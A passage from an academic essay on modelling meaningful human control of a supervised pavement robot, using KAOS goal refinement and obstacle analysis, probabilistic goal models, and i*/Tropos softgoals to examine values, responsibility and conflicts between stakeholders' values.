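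The equality applies only to what the agent *could* do. Its actual behaviour may be more restrictive, so a supervisor who orders a stop at every alert still meets the decision goal. Nozick's account of tracking has two halves, and the formula for the norm expresses only one of them, that the robot halts if there is reason to. To express the other half, a modeller has to add a goal such as Order ⇒ Reason, under which the supervisor orders a stop only when she has reason to.

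Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that an agent cannot realise a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. For each condition, they offer tactics, which are standard ways of refining the goal until every part has an agent that can realise it.

| Why the agent cannot realise the goal | Example | Some of the tactics |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot monitor something the goal refers to | Dispatching software cannot observe where an ambulance actually is | Give the agent access, or introduce a stand-in it can monitor |
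| It cannot control something the goal constrains | Monitoring software cannot make a nurse attend to a patient | Give the agent control, or split the goal at a milestone it does control, such as an alarm |
| The goal depends on the future | A gate must be open if no train will enter the crossing in the next few minutes | Anticipate the condition, or relax the timing |
| Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is free near the incident | Make an exception for such cases, or add a goal that prevents them |
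| The goal has no deadline | An agent can put off what it must do "eventually" for ever | Add a deadline, or replace "eventually" with "next" |

Unlike the list of causes, the catalogue of tactics is incomplete. Letier and van Lamsweerde collected the tactics from published specifications and industrial case studies.

Several of the robot's design requirements look like results of these tactics. The 10-second deadline replaces "halts eventually" with a requirement that an agent can be seen to violate. The alert, like the nurse's alarm, is a milestone that software controls, and it leads to an action that software does not control. The cap on robots per supervisor helps prevent more alerts from arriving at once than anyone could answer within 6 seconds. The matching subgoal in the ambulance case is that an ambulance is always free within 11 minutes of every location.

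The halting goal still needs one more split, a routine engineering step, because the robot's controller only sends a command and the brakes have to stop the wheels.

### Replacing a reason with a button

When an agent cannot monitor a condition, the usual remedy is to substitute another condition and add an accuracy goal stating that the two match. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's example, an autopilot should enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot monitor that directly, so they substitute "the wheels are turning", and then "the wheel sensor is sending pulses". An agent can now realise each subgoal, but the refinement assumes that the plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning. They point out that this assumption is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway.

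*Reason* needs a stand-in too. No sensor measures whether the supervisor has moral reason to stop the robot, so no software agent can realise the tracking norm as written. The obvious stand-in is her order, with an accuracy goal that, allowing for a few seconds' delay, she orders a stop if and only if she has moral reason to:

Order ⇔ Reason

The robot then responds to the order, which it can monitor.

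*From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) gives a similar example from a nuclear power plant. The safety system should inject coolant when water pressure is low, except while the plant is starting up or cooling down normally. The software cannot monitor these phases, so a human operator gets a block button and a reset button. The operator must press "block" when and only when the plant enters one of the phases, and "reset" when and only when it leaves. Both duties are assumptions about the operator, and the software only responds to the buttons.

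In the plant, however, an engineer can check afterwards whether the operator pressed "block" at the right time, because entering start-up is a physical event. Nobody can check the robot's accuracy goal this way, because a log would show when the supervisor gave an order but not whether she had moral reason for it. To find that out, somebody has to watch the recording and make their own moral judgement.

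The difficulty remains even if the modeller makes the supervisor responsible for the accuracy goal. She can realise it only if *Reason* is among the variables she monitors, and the modeller settles that by listing it there. In fact, she monitors a video picture and forms an opinion from it. If a parked van hides the sick man from the camera, she may have moral reason to stop the robot without knowing it. An accurate model would need another accuracy goal, that she judges there is reason to stop if and only if there is such a reason. This goal has the same form as the one that matches wheel pulses to turning wheels, but achieving it requires sound moral judgement and a good view of the pavement.

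Other stand-ins would fit the same pattern. The company could give passers-by a stop button on the robot, or train a classifier to label video scenes "stop" or "go on". If the modeller replaces the supervisor's accuracy goal with StopLabel ⇔ Reason, the proof still holds. The refinement is equally correct whether it relies on a person's order or a classifier's label, although the difference matters greatly to anyone who cares about human control. Letier and van Lamsweerde acknowledge that their tactics generate alternatives but do not help evaluate them. KAOS modellers usually compare alternatives using softgoals, which have no clear-cut test.

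KAOS makes the substitution easy to find. The original goal stays in the diagram, above its substitute and the accuracy goal, and modellers can label the refinement with the tactic they used. An engineer who asks why the robot must halt within 2 seconds of an order can follow the links up to the supervisor's moral reasons and see where the modeller replaced them with the order. A list of time limits alone would not show this. The idealised accuracy goal is also a natural starting point for obstacle analysis, the KAOS technique for finding how goals can fail.

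### What a responsibility link asserts

The nearest thing in KAOS to the tracing norm, which asks for someone who understands the robot, answers for it and can stop it, is the responsibility link between an agent and a goal. For the robot, such a link runs from the supervisor to the decision goal. By Letier and van Lamsweerde's rule, it asserts that

RUN(supervisor) ⊆ HIST(decision goal)

In van Lamsweerde's 2001 tutorial, an agent responsible for a goal "is committed to restrict its behavior", meaning that it acts only in ways that conform to the goal. A wheel sensor can be responsible for an accuracy goal in this sense. The responsibility link does not imply that the agent understands anything or accepts blame, and there is no forum to which it must explain itself. Agents in KAOS are roles, so a goal is assigned to "the supervisor" rather than to whoever is on shift, though the tracing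 condition requires an actual person.

KAOS captures the ability to stop the robot much better. A modeller cannot properly assign the decision goal to the supervisor unless she controls the stop order, so giving her the duty without that control would be a visible error. This covers the part of tracing that Calvert stressed. Van Lamsweerde also shows how a query on the agent model can display everything one overloaded air traffic controller is responsible for. A similar view could help the company set its cap on robots.

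Training can be a goal of its own:

Supervising ⇒ Trained

The company could assign this to an operations manager who controls the rota. A certificate is easy to check, but a trained and assigned supervisor may still not understand the robot.

A more serious problem is that refinement leaves nobody responsible for the tracking norm as a whole. The modeller divides a goal until each part needs only one agent, so the detection software gets the alert goal, the supervisor the decision goal and the controller the halting goal. The modeller cannot assign the whole norm to the operations manager, because she controls neither the brakes nor the supervisor's decisions and so cannot realise it. A KAOS model can therefore be correct, with an agent for every leaf goal, and still lack the person whom the tracing condition requires.

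### KAOS under the five tests

KAOS only partly separates values, norms and requirements. The diagram distinguishes requirements and expectations from the goals above them, and the model keeps descriptions apart from prescriptions. But "passers-by are safe" and "the robot yields when the supervisor has moral reason to stop it" are both goals, so a reader cannot see where the modeller moved from a value to a norm. A goal also becomes a requirement or expectation when a single agent can be made responsible for it, whether or not anyone can test it, so "the supervisor judges rightly" can be a leaf just as "the robot halts within 2 seconds" can.

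A modeller can record the reasons for a step in free-text annotations, the tactic label and sometimes a proof. The label identifies the technical problem the step solved, for example that the software could not monitor something. It does not justify treating the supervisor's order as a morally acceptable substitute for her reasons, and KAOS has no standard element for such a justification.

Context is easier to record. A goal can begin with the condition under which it applies, and domain properties and hypotheses describe the surroundings. If the robots later move from pavements to hospital corridors, an engineer can review each of these statements. But the same list would include moral premises such as coverage, and the engineer might mistake them for facts about pavements.

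KAOS defines conflict precisely, without ranking the goals. Two goals conflict if there is a boundary condition, a situation that can actually occur, in which the system cannot meet both. If a second goal says that the robot must never stand still on a road crossing, the boundary condition is that the supervisor has moral reason to stop the robot while it is in the middle of one. The modeller can record this conflict without resolving it. In the nuclear case, van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve the conflict by writing the start-up exception into the injection goal and its name, so the compromise remains visible. The definition covers only conflicts that show up in behaviour, so it would cover a disagreement about what accountability means only if that disagreement led to incompatible behaviour.

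The responsibility link shows who has to act. KAOS has also used "wish" links to show which agents want a goal, mainly so that modellers avoid giving a task to somebody whose other wishes conflict with it, and van Lamsweerde suggests recording who owns each goal. A company could use these links and ownership records to show who holds a value. The people the tracking norm protects are harder to place. A passer-by can enter the model as an object that the robot must detect, or as an agent with expectations to meet, such as not stepping out in front of it, but neither role records that the robot owes her anything.

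## How does obstacle analysis find the ways human control can fail?

The KAOS model of the robot assumes that supervisors notice every alert, decide within 6 seconds and never lose the network. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, call such goals too ideal, because people, devices and programs will sometimes break them. They want engineers to look for the exceptions while writing the goals, when they can still give a task to somebody else or change how much of it a machine does. By the time programmers handle exceptions in code, the division of work between the software and the people around it has already been decided.

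### What counts as an obstacle

An obstacle is a condition that would prevent the system from meeting a goal. Formally, O is an obstacle to the goal G in the domain Dom if two things hold:

- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G: the obstacle and the domain properties together imply that the goal fails.
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false: the domain properties allow the obstacle to occur.

The second condition keeps engineers from planning for situations that cannot occur. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a running device has low pressure. An alarm that stayed silent at low pressure while the device was both running and starting up would violate this goal, but engineers don't have to guard against that case if the device cannot be in both states at once.

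A set of obstacles is complete if the goal holds whenever none of them occurs:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

In the autopilot example, three obstacles to the assumption about the wheels are aquaplaning, blocked wheels and wheels that are not out. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that this set is complete only if the domain properties state that the wheels turn in all other cases. Completeness therefore depends on what the modeller knows, or claims to know. A modeller who adds that statement too readily gets a complete set without having looked for a fourth cause.

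### From a goal to its obstacles

The search starts from the leaf goals, since obstacles to a high-level goal are too broad to be of much use. One of the robot's leaf goals is the decision goal:

Alert ∧ Reason ⇒ ◊≤6s Order

First the modeller negates it:

◊(Alert ∧ Reason ∧ □≤6s ¬Order)

The symbol □ means "always", so the formula describes a moment when an alert has reached the supervisor, she has moral reason to stop the robot, and 6 seconds go by without an order.

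Next comes regression, which means working backwards through the domain properties to find out why the order might not come. The modeller looks for something that must be true before the supervisor can give an order. She must have noticed the alert, for example, so Order ⇒ Noticed. If she has not noticed it, there is no order, and the modeller can replace ¬Order with ¬Noticed:

◊(Alert ∧ Reason ∧ □≤6s ¬Noticed)

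Other necessary conditions give other obstacles. The supervisor needs a working video picture, and she has to believe there is reason to stop. The list of domain properties can start short, because the modeller can add to it by asking experienced supervisors what they need to decide.

The modeller then refines each obstacle into a tree, much as with goals. The supervisor may miss an alert because she has left her desk *or* because she is busy with another robot. She may lose the picture only if her main screen *and* the spare one fail. The modeller can stop refining an obstacle once it is specific enough that someone can describe how it would happen and choose a response. To check for gaps, the modeller writes down the case where the goal fails even though no listed obstacle occurs, and asks whether anything in the domain rules it out.

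Formal derivation takes time, so van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer a checklist. An agent who has to monitor something may get the information late, never get it, or hold a false belief about it. The checklist includes causes of false beliefs, such as outdated information, a wrong inference, or confusing one object with another. For example, a supervisor might stop robot 7 when robot 9 is the one about to drive through the people around the sick man. Pilots sometimes lose track of what the cockpit software is doing, and this "mode confusion" has contributed to a significant number of critical incidents.

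The checklist suits human control well, because tracking and tracing both depend on what people understand. In KAOS, an agent knows P if she believes P and P is true. This distinction between belief and knowledge also lets a modeller write an obstacle in which the supervisor wrongly believes there is no reason to stop the robot, so moral error becomes one of the things the company has to plan for.

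### What to do about an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list tactics for resolving an obstacle. The robot examples below are invented and concern an alert that the supervisor fails to answer.

| Tactic | What the modeller does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Finds a way to meet the parent goal without the obstructed subgoal | The robot waits for permission before passing any group of people |
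| Agent substitution | Gives the goal to a different agent | A steward walking beside the robot gives the stop order |
| Obstacle prevention | Adds a goal that the obstacle never occurs | An alarm grows louder until the supervisor responds |
| Goal weakening | Rewrites the goal so that it no longer covers the obstructed cases | The norm exempts times when several alerts arrive at once |
| Domain transformation | Changes the surroundings so that the obstacle cannot occur or no longer matters | The city gives robots a lane of their own |
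| Obstacle reduction | Makes the obstacle rarer, for instance through rewards or penalties | The company pays a bonus for prompt answers |
| Goal restoration | Adds a goal that the system soon recovers | A second alert follows the missed one |
| Weak mitigation | Secures a weaker version of the goal | The robot slows to a crawl if no order comes |
| Strong mitigation | Secures a parent goal although the subgoal fails | The robot halts by itself if no order comes |
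| Doing nothing | Accepts the obstacle | The company tolerates a very rare lapse |

Like the tactics for assigning goals, the tactics for resolving obstacles are not ranked morally. Agent substitution could mean posting a steward on the pavement or replacing the supervisor with a classifier. Goal weakening is sensible when an engineer has promised more than any machine can deliver. Weakening a norm, however, reduces what the company owes to passers-by, and the company can then report that it always complies.

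### Crews who took the wrong ambulance

The London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system had two major failures in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier used the official inquiry's report to reconstruct the system's goals. They assigned the leaf goals to the dispatch software, the radio network, the printers at the stations, the terminals in the vehicles, the crews and others, and derived obstacles to each goal. Then they compared the obstacles with what had gone wrong.

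Their obstacles covered the problems that had occurred, such as messages lost in radio blackspots and crews pressing their status buttons in the wrong order or not at all. The obstacles also covered many problems that could have occurred but did not. Since the analysts built the model from the report on the failures, the match does not show that somebody working in 1991 would have found the same obstacles. Stronger evidence comes from a standard example, a program that schedules meetings. Colin Potts had found 17 obstacles in it informally, and the formal techniques generated all of them and a dozen more.

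One London obstacle that bears directly on human control was that crews sometimes took a different ambulance from the one the software had allocated. Possible causes included a mix-up over the order, an allocated ambulance that was out of service or not at the station, and established practice. Van Lamsweerde and Letier mention several resolutions. The crew could report the switch by radio, an automatic system could prevent an ambulance from leaving unless its own terminal had received the order, or the software could leave the choice of vehicle to the crew.

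The automatic lock would stop a crew that had mixed up its orders, and it would also stop one that sensibly took the next vehicle because its own was out of service. In obstacle analysis, both count as the same kind of obstacle because both depart from the goal as written. But people are often kept in charge of a machine so that they can depart from the plan when it is wrong. Before resolving an obstacle in which someone doesn't act as the software requires, the modeller should ask whether that person might have had a good reason.

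### Putting numbers on the tree

A company cannot guard against every obstacle, so it needs to know which ones matter most. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2014), in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, use a version of the method in which goals and obstacles have probabilities. A goal's probability is the share of applicable cases in which the system does what the goal prescribes. Each goal can have a required degree of satisfaction, which is the minimum probability set by a regulation or the people concerned. For instance, a British standard that Cailliau cites requires ambulance services to answer 75 per cent of "Category A" calls within 8 minutes and 95 per cent within 19.

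The calculation runs from the bottom of the obstacle tree to the top of the goal tree:

1. Experts estimate how likely each leaf obstacle is, if no measurements exist.
2. The modeller combines the estimates up the obstacle tree. In Cailliau's nuclear example, a pump loses its main source of power only if the primary supply and the diesel generator both fail. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and assuming independence, both fail in 0.02 of cases.
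3. The modeller continues up the goal tree. A parent goal needs all its subgoals, so whatever obstructs one of them obstructs the parent.
4. The modeller compares the result with the required degree of satisfaction.

Experts may disagree, and there is no neutral way to average their estimates. If one puts the chance of a cabling failure at 0.3 and another at 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.20 and the geometric mean is about 0.17. The arithmetic mean gives consistent results when obstacles are alternatives, and the geometric mean does so when they must occur together. No average in the family Cailliau considers gives consistent results in both cases.

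For the robot, suppose that every hazard produces an alert and that the alert arrives on time. The supervisor notices it in 95 per cent of cases, decides in time in 90 per cent, and the robot carries out the halt in 99.9 per cent. These figures are invented. If the three are independent, the robot halts in time with probability

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.999 ≈ 0.854

The figure is 0.096 short of the required 0.95. Better brakes would hardly raise it. It would rise to 0.899 if the supervisor noticed every alert, or to 0.949 if she always decided in time, so neither improvement would be enough alone.

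Cailliau warns that independence between obstacles is hard to guarantee, because a single power cut can disable both a pump and a valve. Similarly, a supervisor with too many robots to watch may both miss alerts and decide slowly. The two obstacles would then often occur together, so more cases would be free of both than if they were independent. But slow decisions alone prevent a timely halt in 10 per cent of cases, so the robot can halt in time in at most 90 per cent, however much the obstacles overlap.

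### The automatic halt

The obvious remedy is strong mitigation. If the supervisor has not answered within 6 seconds of an alert, the robot halts by itself within another 2. She now needs two buttons, "stop" and "go on", because her silence no longer means that the robot can proceed. If she never presses "go on" when there is reason to stop, the robot fails to halt only when the halt itself goes wrong, so it halts in time in about 99.9 per cent of cases. The share of cases in which a person decides stays at 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90).

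The automatic halt is a good countermeasure by the method's standards. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call a countermeasure valid if the obstacle does not also obstruct it and if it helps guarantee some goal above the obstructed one, possibly in a weakened form. An unnoticed alert does not prevent the halt, and the robot stops for the sick man as the parent goal requires. They also prove that a valid countermeasure makes at least one root goal more likely to hold, though not necessarily all of them.

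Strong mitigation is harmless when the failed subgoal was only a means to another goal. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example of a mine, pumps keep the water down so that nobody drowns. If too much water flows in, an alarm sounds and the miners leave. The mine floods but everybody survives, which was the only reason to keep it dry. The robot is different because part of the purpose of having a supervisor was for a person to make a timely decision.

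The goal model can lose that point even if its logic is correct. The parent goal, Reason ⇒ ◊≤10s Halted, requires a halt but doesn't specify who must cause it. Once the automatic halt is in the model, the parent can be proved without the decision goal, provided that the supervisor never presses "go on" wrongly. A refinement should contain no superfluous subgoals, so a careful modeller could justifiably delete the decision goal. The supervisor would then only have to avoid pressing "go on" wrongly, which she could do without paying attention.

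To prevent this, the company has to make human decision a goal of its own:

Alert ⇒ ◊≤6s (Order ∨ GoOn)

This goal needs its own required degree of satisfaction and its own place directly under the control norm, so that meeting the stopping goal cannot make it redundant. With a required degree of 0.95, the model now gives 0.999 for stopping, which repairs the safety goal, but only 0.855 for deciding, so the control norm is still not met.

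The automatic halt is worth keeping because it makes passers-by much safer, but the company needs another measure to improve human control. In the London case, one resolution passed an unanswered call to another ambulance. The company could similarly send every alert to two supervisors at once. If each had the same independent chance of deciding in time, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.145² ≈ 97.9 per cent of cases. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because each supervisor would receive more alerts and might leave the answer to the other.

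The automatic halt could also create new problems. If nobody answers a false alarm, the robot still stops, and a robot standing still on a road crossing is a hazard. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that a new goal may interfere with old ones, so the modeller has to check for conflicts again.

### What the method cannot find

Every obstacle begins as the negation of a goal. Suppose the robots' cameras film everyone on the pavement and the company keeps the recordings for years. If no goal in the model concerns privacy, an analyst can find a complete set of obstacles to every goal without coming across the recordings. Similarly, the analysis could not reveal the absence of human decision until the company made human decision a goal.

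Writing the value down may not be enough, because the kind of goal it becomes also matters. Van Lamsweerde's (2012) lecture slides, *Risk-Driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, link risk analysis to goals with a clear-cut test, not to softgoals. His example of a softgoal is reducing the stress of air traffic controllers. If the company pays bonuses for prompt answers, the supervisors' stress may become an important drawback of meeting the decision goal. A softgoal of reducing that stress could count against the bonuses when options are compared, but it would have no formula from which to derive obstacles.

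A defender of the method can reply that these cases only show that the model's goal is missing or too vague, and that the remedy is to ask more people what they care about. This is a fair answer for privacy and stress, but it works less well for harms that a goal permits. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 people for whom it ought to stop, 50 of them in wheelchairs, and its software is poor at recognising wheelchairs. It halts in time for 98 per cent of the others but only 60 per cent of the wheelchair users. Overall, it halts in time for 961 of the 1,000 people, which is above the required 95 per cent.

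The goal is met under the 2014 definition. Cailliau's later definition is stricter because it uses the lowest probability of meeting the goal in any possible state of the system, instead of the share of all cases in which the goal is met. If the model has a separate state for a wheelchair user in the robot's path, that probability falls to at most 0.60 and the violation becomes visible. This is an improvement, but it works only if somebody thought of wheelchairs when choosing the model's variables.

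Even the stricter definition doesn't cover everyone the robot fails to stop for. Suppose the robot halts in time for 96 per cent of people in every state. The goal is then correctly stated and fully met, so there is no missing goal to add. But the robot did not stop in time for the other 4 per cent, who also had a claim that it should. The company may owe each of them an explanation or an apology, but nobody could infer that from the model, because it contains no failed goal.

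## What happens when values enter i* as softgoals?

In the KAOS model, a passer-by is mainly something for the robot to detect. An i* modeller starts with the people and organisations around a machine and asks what each one wants and whom they rely on to get it. Because values belong to people, i* seems to suit them better than KAOS does. The obvious way to enter a value is as a softgoal, which is a goal that people can meet well enough but not completely.

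*Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* (Yu, 1997) presents i* as a language for the stage before requirements are listed, when the engineer needs to know why people want a system and whose interests it serves. Its example is a meeting scheduler. Before the software is introduced, the organiser relies on participants to give their free dates, agree to a date and attend. Afterwards, the software collects the dates and agreements, but the organiser still relies on participants to attend, because he, not the software, has a stake in their attendance. A designer can use an i* diagram to see where people still rely on each other after automation.

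### What the supervisor depends on

Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016), in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*, set out a common core for the many dialects of i*. Its actors can be people, organisations or technical systems, and the diagram can contain four kinds of thing that they want:

- a goal, which is a state of affairs with clear-cut criteria of achievement;
- a quality, which is an attribute that the actor wants at some level, exact or vague;
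- a task, which is a set of actions that the actor wants somebody to carry out;
- a resource, which is a physical thing or a piece of information that a task needs.

Qualities replaced the softgoals of the original language. Tropos and GRL, two methods that build on i*, kept the older word.

A dependency is a link by which one actor relies on another for one of these four things. The kind of thing determines how much freedom the second actor has. With a goal or a quality, that actor chooses how to bring it about. With a task, the actor has to follow a prescribed procedure, and with a resource it only has to hand something over. The robot's main dependencies might look like this:

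| Who relies | On whom | For what | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Supervisor | Stopping the robot when there is moral reason to | Quality |
| Supervisor | Robot | An alert and a video picture | Resource |
| Supervisor | Robot | Halting on her order | Task |
| Supervisor | Company | Few enough robots to watch | Goal |
| Passer-by | Company | Safety on the pavement | Quality |
| Passer-by | Company | Privacy | Quality |

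The first dependency is for a quality because moral reason has no clear-cut criteria. This kind of dependency leaves the supervisor free to judge each case. If the company relied on her for a task instead, such as "press stop at every alert", she would lose that freedom. The difference between these two jobs was one condition inside a formula in KAOS, but in i* it is a cloud instead of a hexagon, which a manager can see without knowing any logic.

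The fourth row matters most for control. The supervisor is responsible for the stop, but she can make it in time only if the company gives her few enough robots to watch. Yu calls an actor in her position vulnerable, because she fails if the actor she relies on does not deliver. Suppose three supervisors watch 30 robots and the company cuts the shift to two. Each now has 15 robots instead of 10, and the log will record any missed alert under a supervisor's name. An investigator who follows the dependency one step further will reach the company's staffing decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to avoid this mismatch between a person's responsibility and her power to meet it.

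The guide has a helpful rule that a modeller cannot refine an element or add contributions to it if the actor relies on somebody else for it, because the actor cannot or does not want to meet it alone. The modeller therefore has to split "decide within 6 seconds" into the supervisor's part, judging the picture, and the company's part, providing a manageable number of robots.

The language also separates roles from agents, which are particular people or organisations. Where KAOS has only "the supervisor", an i* modeller can add an agent, say Mariam, and link her to the role she plays. The link identifies someone the company could ask, though it doesn't show whether Mariam understands the robot. GRL doesn't distinguish between types of actor, according to *Goal Modeling Education with GRL* (Amyot, 2015), so a GRL modeller would have to include the type in the actor's name.

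Two actors cannot share one dependency, because one may get what it relies on while the other does not. Wheelchair users could therefore appear as a special kind of passer-by with their own dependency for safety, but only if the modeller thought to include them. That dependency would have given the company a reason to check how often the robot stopped for wheelchair users, and it would have found the low figure that the overall average hid.

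A dependency in i* records only that one actor relies on another, not whether the first has a right to what it relies on. A pickpocket relies on passers-by to be distracted and would be worse off if they paid attention, so this is a correct dependency in i*. It has the same symbol as a passer-by's reliance on the company for her safety. Yu also lets modellers mark a dependency as critical, but the mark shows only how much is at stake for the person who relies on somebody.

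### From plus and minus signs to a score

Contribution links connect the elements of a diagram to its qualities. A task *makes* or *breaks* a quality if it provides sufficient evidence for or against that quality, and *helps* or *hurts* the quality if the evidence is weak. For instance, recording the pavement on video helps accountability and hurts privacy.

Software can then pass labels such as "satisfied" and "denied" along the links. Yu expects people to step in from time to time, because deciding whether a softgoal is satisfied well enough takes judgement. He calls a routine workable if the actor can carry it out, and viable if it also meets the actor's softgoals well enough. Comparing diaries by hand to find a meeting date is workable, but the organiser may find it too slow to be viable, while the participants may have no complaint.

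In GRL, which ITU-T (2012), the telecommunications standards body, includes in its User Requirements Notation, the labels can be numbers from −100 to 100. Hassine and Hassine (2026), in *Towards Satisfaction Analysis of GRL Model Images Using Vision-Enabled LLMs*, describe the rules:

- A goal that needs all its parts gets the lowest of their scores.
- A goal that needs any one of its parts gets the highest.
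- For contributions, the analyst multiplies each source's score by the weight of its link, adds the results, and caps the total at 100 or −100.
- An element that depends on another cannot score higher than the other does.
- An actor's score is the average of its elements' scores, weighted by how important each element is to the actor.

Suppose the supervisor's judgement scores 90 but staffing scores 40. Her decision goal needs both, so it takes the lower score, 40. Even if more training raised her judgement to 100, the decision goal would still score 40. This result is useful because companies often respond to an accident by offering training.

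Hassine and Hassine had GPT-5.5 calculate such scores from images of diagrams. It sometimes misread large or low-resolution diagrams, but when it recovered the structure correctly, its calculations were right in every case they evaluated. The hard part is choosing the input numbers, because someone has to judge that video hurts privacy by 50 and not by 20, and a later reviewer will want to know why.

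In Yu's original framework, an analyst can attach such reasons to an assessment as beliefs and then examine whether they are credible. One such belief might be that comparing diaries works because the organiser has done it that way for years. The University of Toronto's *GRL Ontology* also lists beliefs among the elements of GRL. When the i* community standardised the language as iStar 2.0, it left beliefs out of the four elements, although they would have been the most useful element for justifying a step from a value to a norm.

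### Values in a conference system

In 2009 Facebook made users' profile pictures and the pages they liked public, and stopped letting them choose who could see their friend lists. Many users were outraged. Detweiler, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Principles for value-sensitive agent-oriented software engineering*, describe this as a clash between the company's value of openness and its users' values of privacy and autonomy. They argue that such clashes often come to light only after people start using the software, and propose six principles for identifying them during design.

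They used Tropos to test how far developers could follow the principles with an existing method. Developers use Tropos to design systems of autonomous programs, and they work with i*-style actors and goals from the first analysis onwards. The test case was a system for managing academic conferences, through which authors submit papers and reviewers assess them. Detweiler (2016) reprints the study as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Accounting for Values in Design*.

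The researchers interviewed people from each group about the harms and benefits of such a system, and worked out with them which values lay behind their answers. Authors disliked reviewers' anonymity because they could not judge a reviewer's expertise and an anonymous reviewer could ride a "hobby horse". They liked their own anonymity because it kept academic rank out of the judgement. The underlying values were transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. Reviewers valued their anonymity because it let them be as critical as they thought necessary. One programme chair worried that seeing authors' names could lead to gender or ethnic bias.

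The study also included publishers, researchers in general, and the public and government, who benefit from good research without using the system. The researchers who ran the study included themselves as designers, and noticed that they shared many of the authors' and reviewers' values because they had been both. Most interviewees had also held several of these roles, so some may have attributed a value to one role that they held in another.

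Tropos has only one element for representing all these values, the softgoal. In the model, the author's goal of knowing the reviewer's identity contributes positively to softgoals for transparency and accountability. The reviewer's goal of anonymity contributes positively to softgoals for privacy and scientific integrity. The author depends on the programme chair to disclose the reviewer's name, while the reviewer depends on the chair to protect it.

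| Principle | How Tropos did |
|---|---|
| Elicit the relevant values of all stakeholders, including designers | Partly: it leaves out designers and people who never use the system |
| Address stakeholders' values in every phase of design | Yes, if values are softgoals |
| Discuss conflicts between designers' and stakeholders' values with whoever ordered the system | No: designers do not appear in the model |
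| Make the relevant values concrete throughout the design process | Yes, if values are softgoals |
| Justify and evaluate design decisions by those concrete values | Partly, through contribution links |
| Make conflicts between values clear and address them with stakeholders | Partly at best |

Before the case study, the researchers say the last principle is in no way part of Tropos, but afterwards they say Tropos satisfies it to some extent. They are firmer about the two "ifs" in the table. Tropos can follow the principles only if designers treat values as softgoals, and the researchers think designers should not do that.

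### Can the diagram show two values in conflict?

Their first complaint is that Tropos allows only one link between two softgoals, which must be decomposition, means-end or contribution. None of these expresses a mutual conflict between two equally basic values such as transparency and privacy. The modeller could add a higher softgoal, say "a good conference", to which transparency contributes positively and privacy negatively. But that would imply that privacy makes a conference worse, which the reviewers would deny. The added softgoal also turns both values into means, so it doesn't help with values that people hold as ends.

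In iStar 2.0, a modeller can draw a "hurt" link from one quality to another, such as from transparency to privacy. But this link goes in only one direction, and it overstates the conflict, because a conference can become more transparent by publishing its acceptance rate without reducing anyone's privacy. The two values conflict over whether to reveal reviewers' names. A better diagram would include a task, "reveal reviewers' names", that helps transparency and hurts privacy. This shows where the values conflict without ranking them, which fits van de Poel's observation that often only the specifications of two values conflict.

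This repair works well inside one actor, but the conference system involves several. The chair would reveal the names, the authors want transparency and the reviewers want privacy. Detweiler reports that in Tropos the modellers could connect a goal passed to the chair with an author's value only through a "why-link", which gives the reason for a dependency and has no plus or minus sign. Conflicts between different people's values, which mattered most, were therefore the hardest to draw.

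Other languages related to i* handle conflicts better. In *Privacy-Aware Trust Negotiation*, Rios, Fernandez-Gago and Lopez extended one of them, SI*, with formal rules that let software detect privacy conflicts in a model. A language designer can therefore add the conflict link that Tropos lacks.

Another case in the thesis is harder to draw, because the conflict lies within a single value. In a workshop about a system for analysing geographical data, participants decided that an official who makes decisions about flood risk could, out of concern for her own job, either want figures on how uncertain the data were or prefer not to have them. If she gets the figures, she is responsible for interpreting the data, and if she doesn't, the technical experts are. A modeller would have to say that reporting the figures both helps and hurts the same quality. Adding up the plus and minus would hide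 the participants' finding that the design determines who will be answerable.

### Is it wrong to miss a softgoal?

The second complaint, which would remain even if Tropos had a conflict link, is that representing a value as a softgoal loses both the judgement that something is good and the resulting norm that people should pursue it. Detweiler and colleagues draw on Miceli and Castelfranchi, for whom values are "assumptions (more precisely, evaluations)". A goal is a state in somebody's mind that regulates what they do, whereas a value is a judgement that gives rise to a norm. Someone who values honesty, for example, accepts the norm "be honest". People regard violating a value as wrong, but failing to achieve a goal is not wrong in itself.

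Suppose the robot company has one softgoal for low electricity use and another for privacy. Both are clouds in the diagram, and both can score −50. For electricity use, that score means the company has a large bill, while for privacy it means the company may have wronged everyone who walked past its robots. A reader unfamiliar with the subject could not tell from the symbols which softgoal carries which consequence.

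The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* takes the opposite view. It proposes introducing values into programs as goals that ground the values' meaning, with norms as the means of steering a society of programs towards good outcomes. There is a practical case for this, since a program cannot act on "privacy is good" until somebody gives it a goal. But in van de Poel's terms, that is an argument for having goals below the value, and Detweiler and colleagues are right to object to replacing the value with goals.

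Their argument about wrongness is less convincing, because falling short of a value is not always wrong. Beauty is a value, but a company that could have made its robots more beautiful has not wronged anybody. Whether a shortfall is a violation depends on a norm that sets how much people may expect. Neither a softgoal nor a box labelled "privacy" includes such a threshold.

This matters for their remedy, which is to give values their own element in Tropos. The modeller would connect each value to the people who hold it and to the norms and goals it generates, and could add a conflict link between values. The stakeholders would include designers and people who are affected by the system but don't use it. For the robot, a reader could then see that privacy is a value, that passers-by hold it, and that it conflicts with the accountability for which the company wants video. They also think norms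 should be represented, but leave that outside the scope of their study. Without a representation of norms, the new element restores the judgement that privacy is good, but the model still doesn't distinguish falling short from doing wrong. They also want to record how important each value is to its holder, so that designers can set priorities, but that could bring back the ranking that a plain conflict link avoids.

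### Duties borrowed from the law

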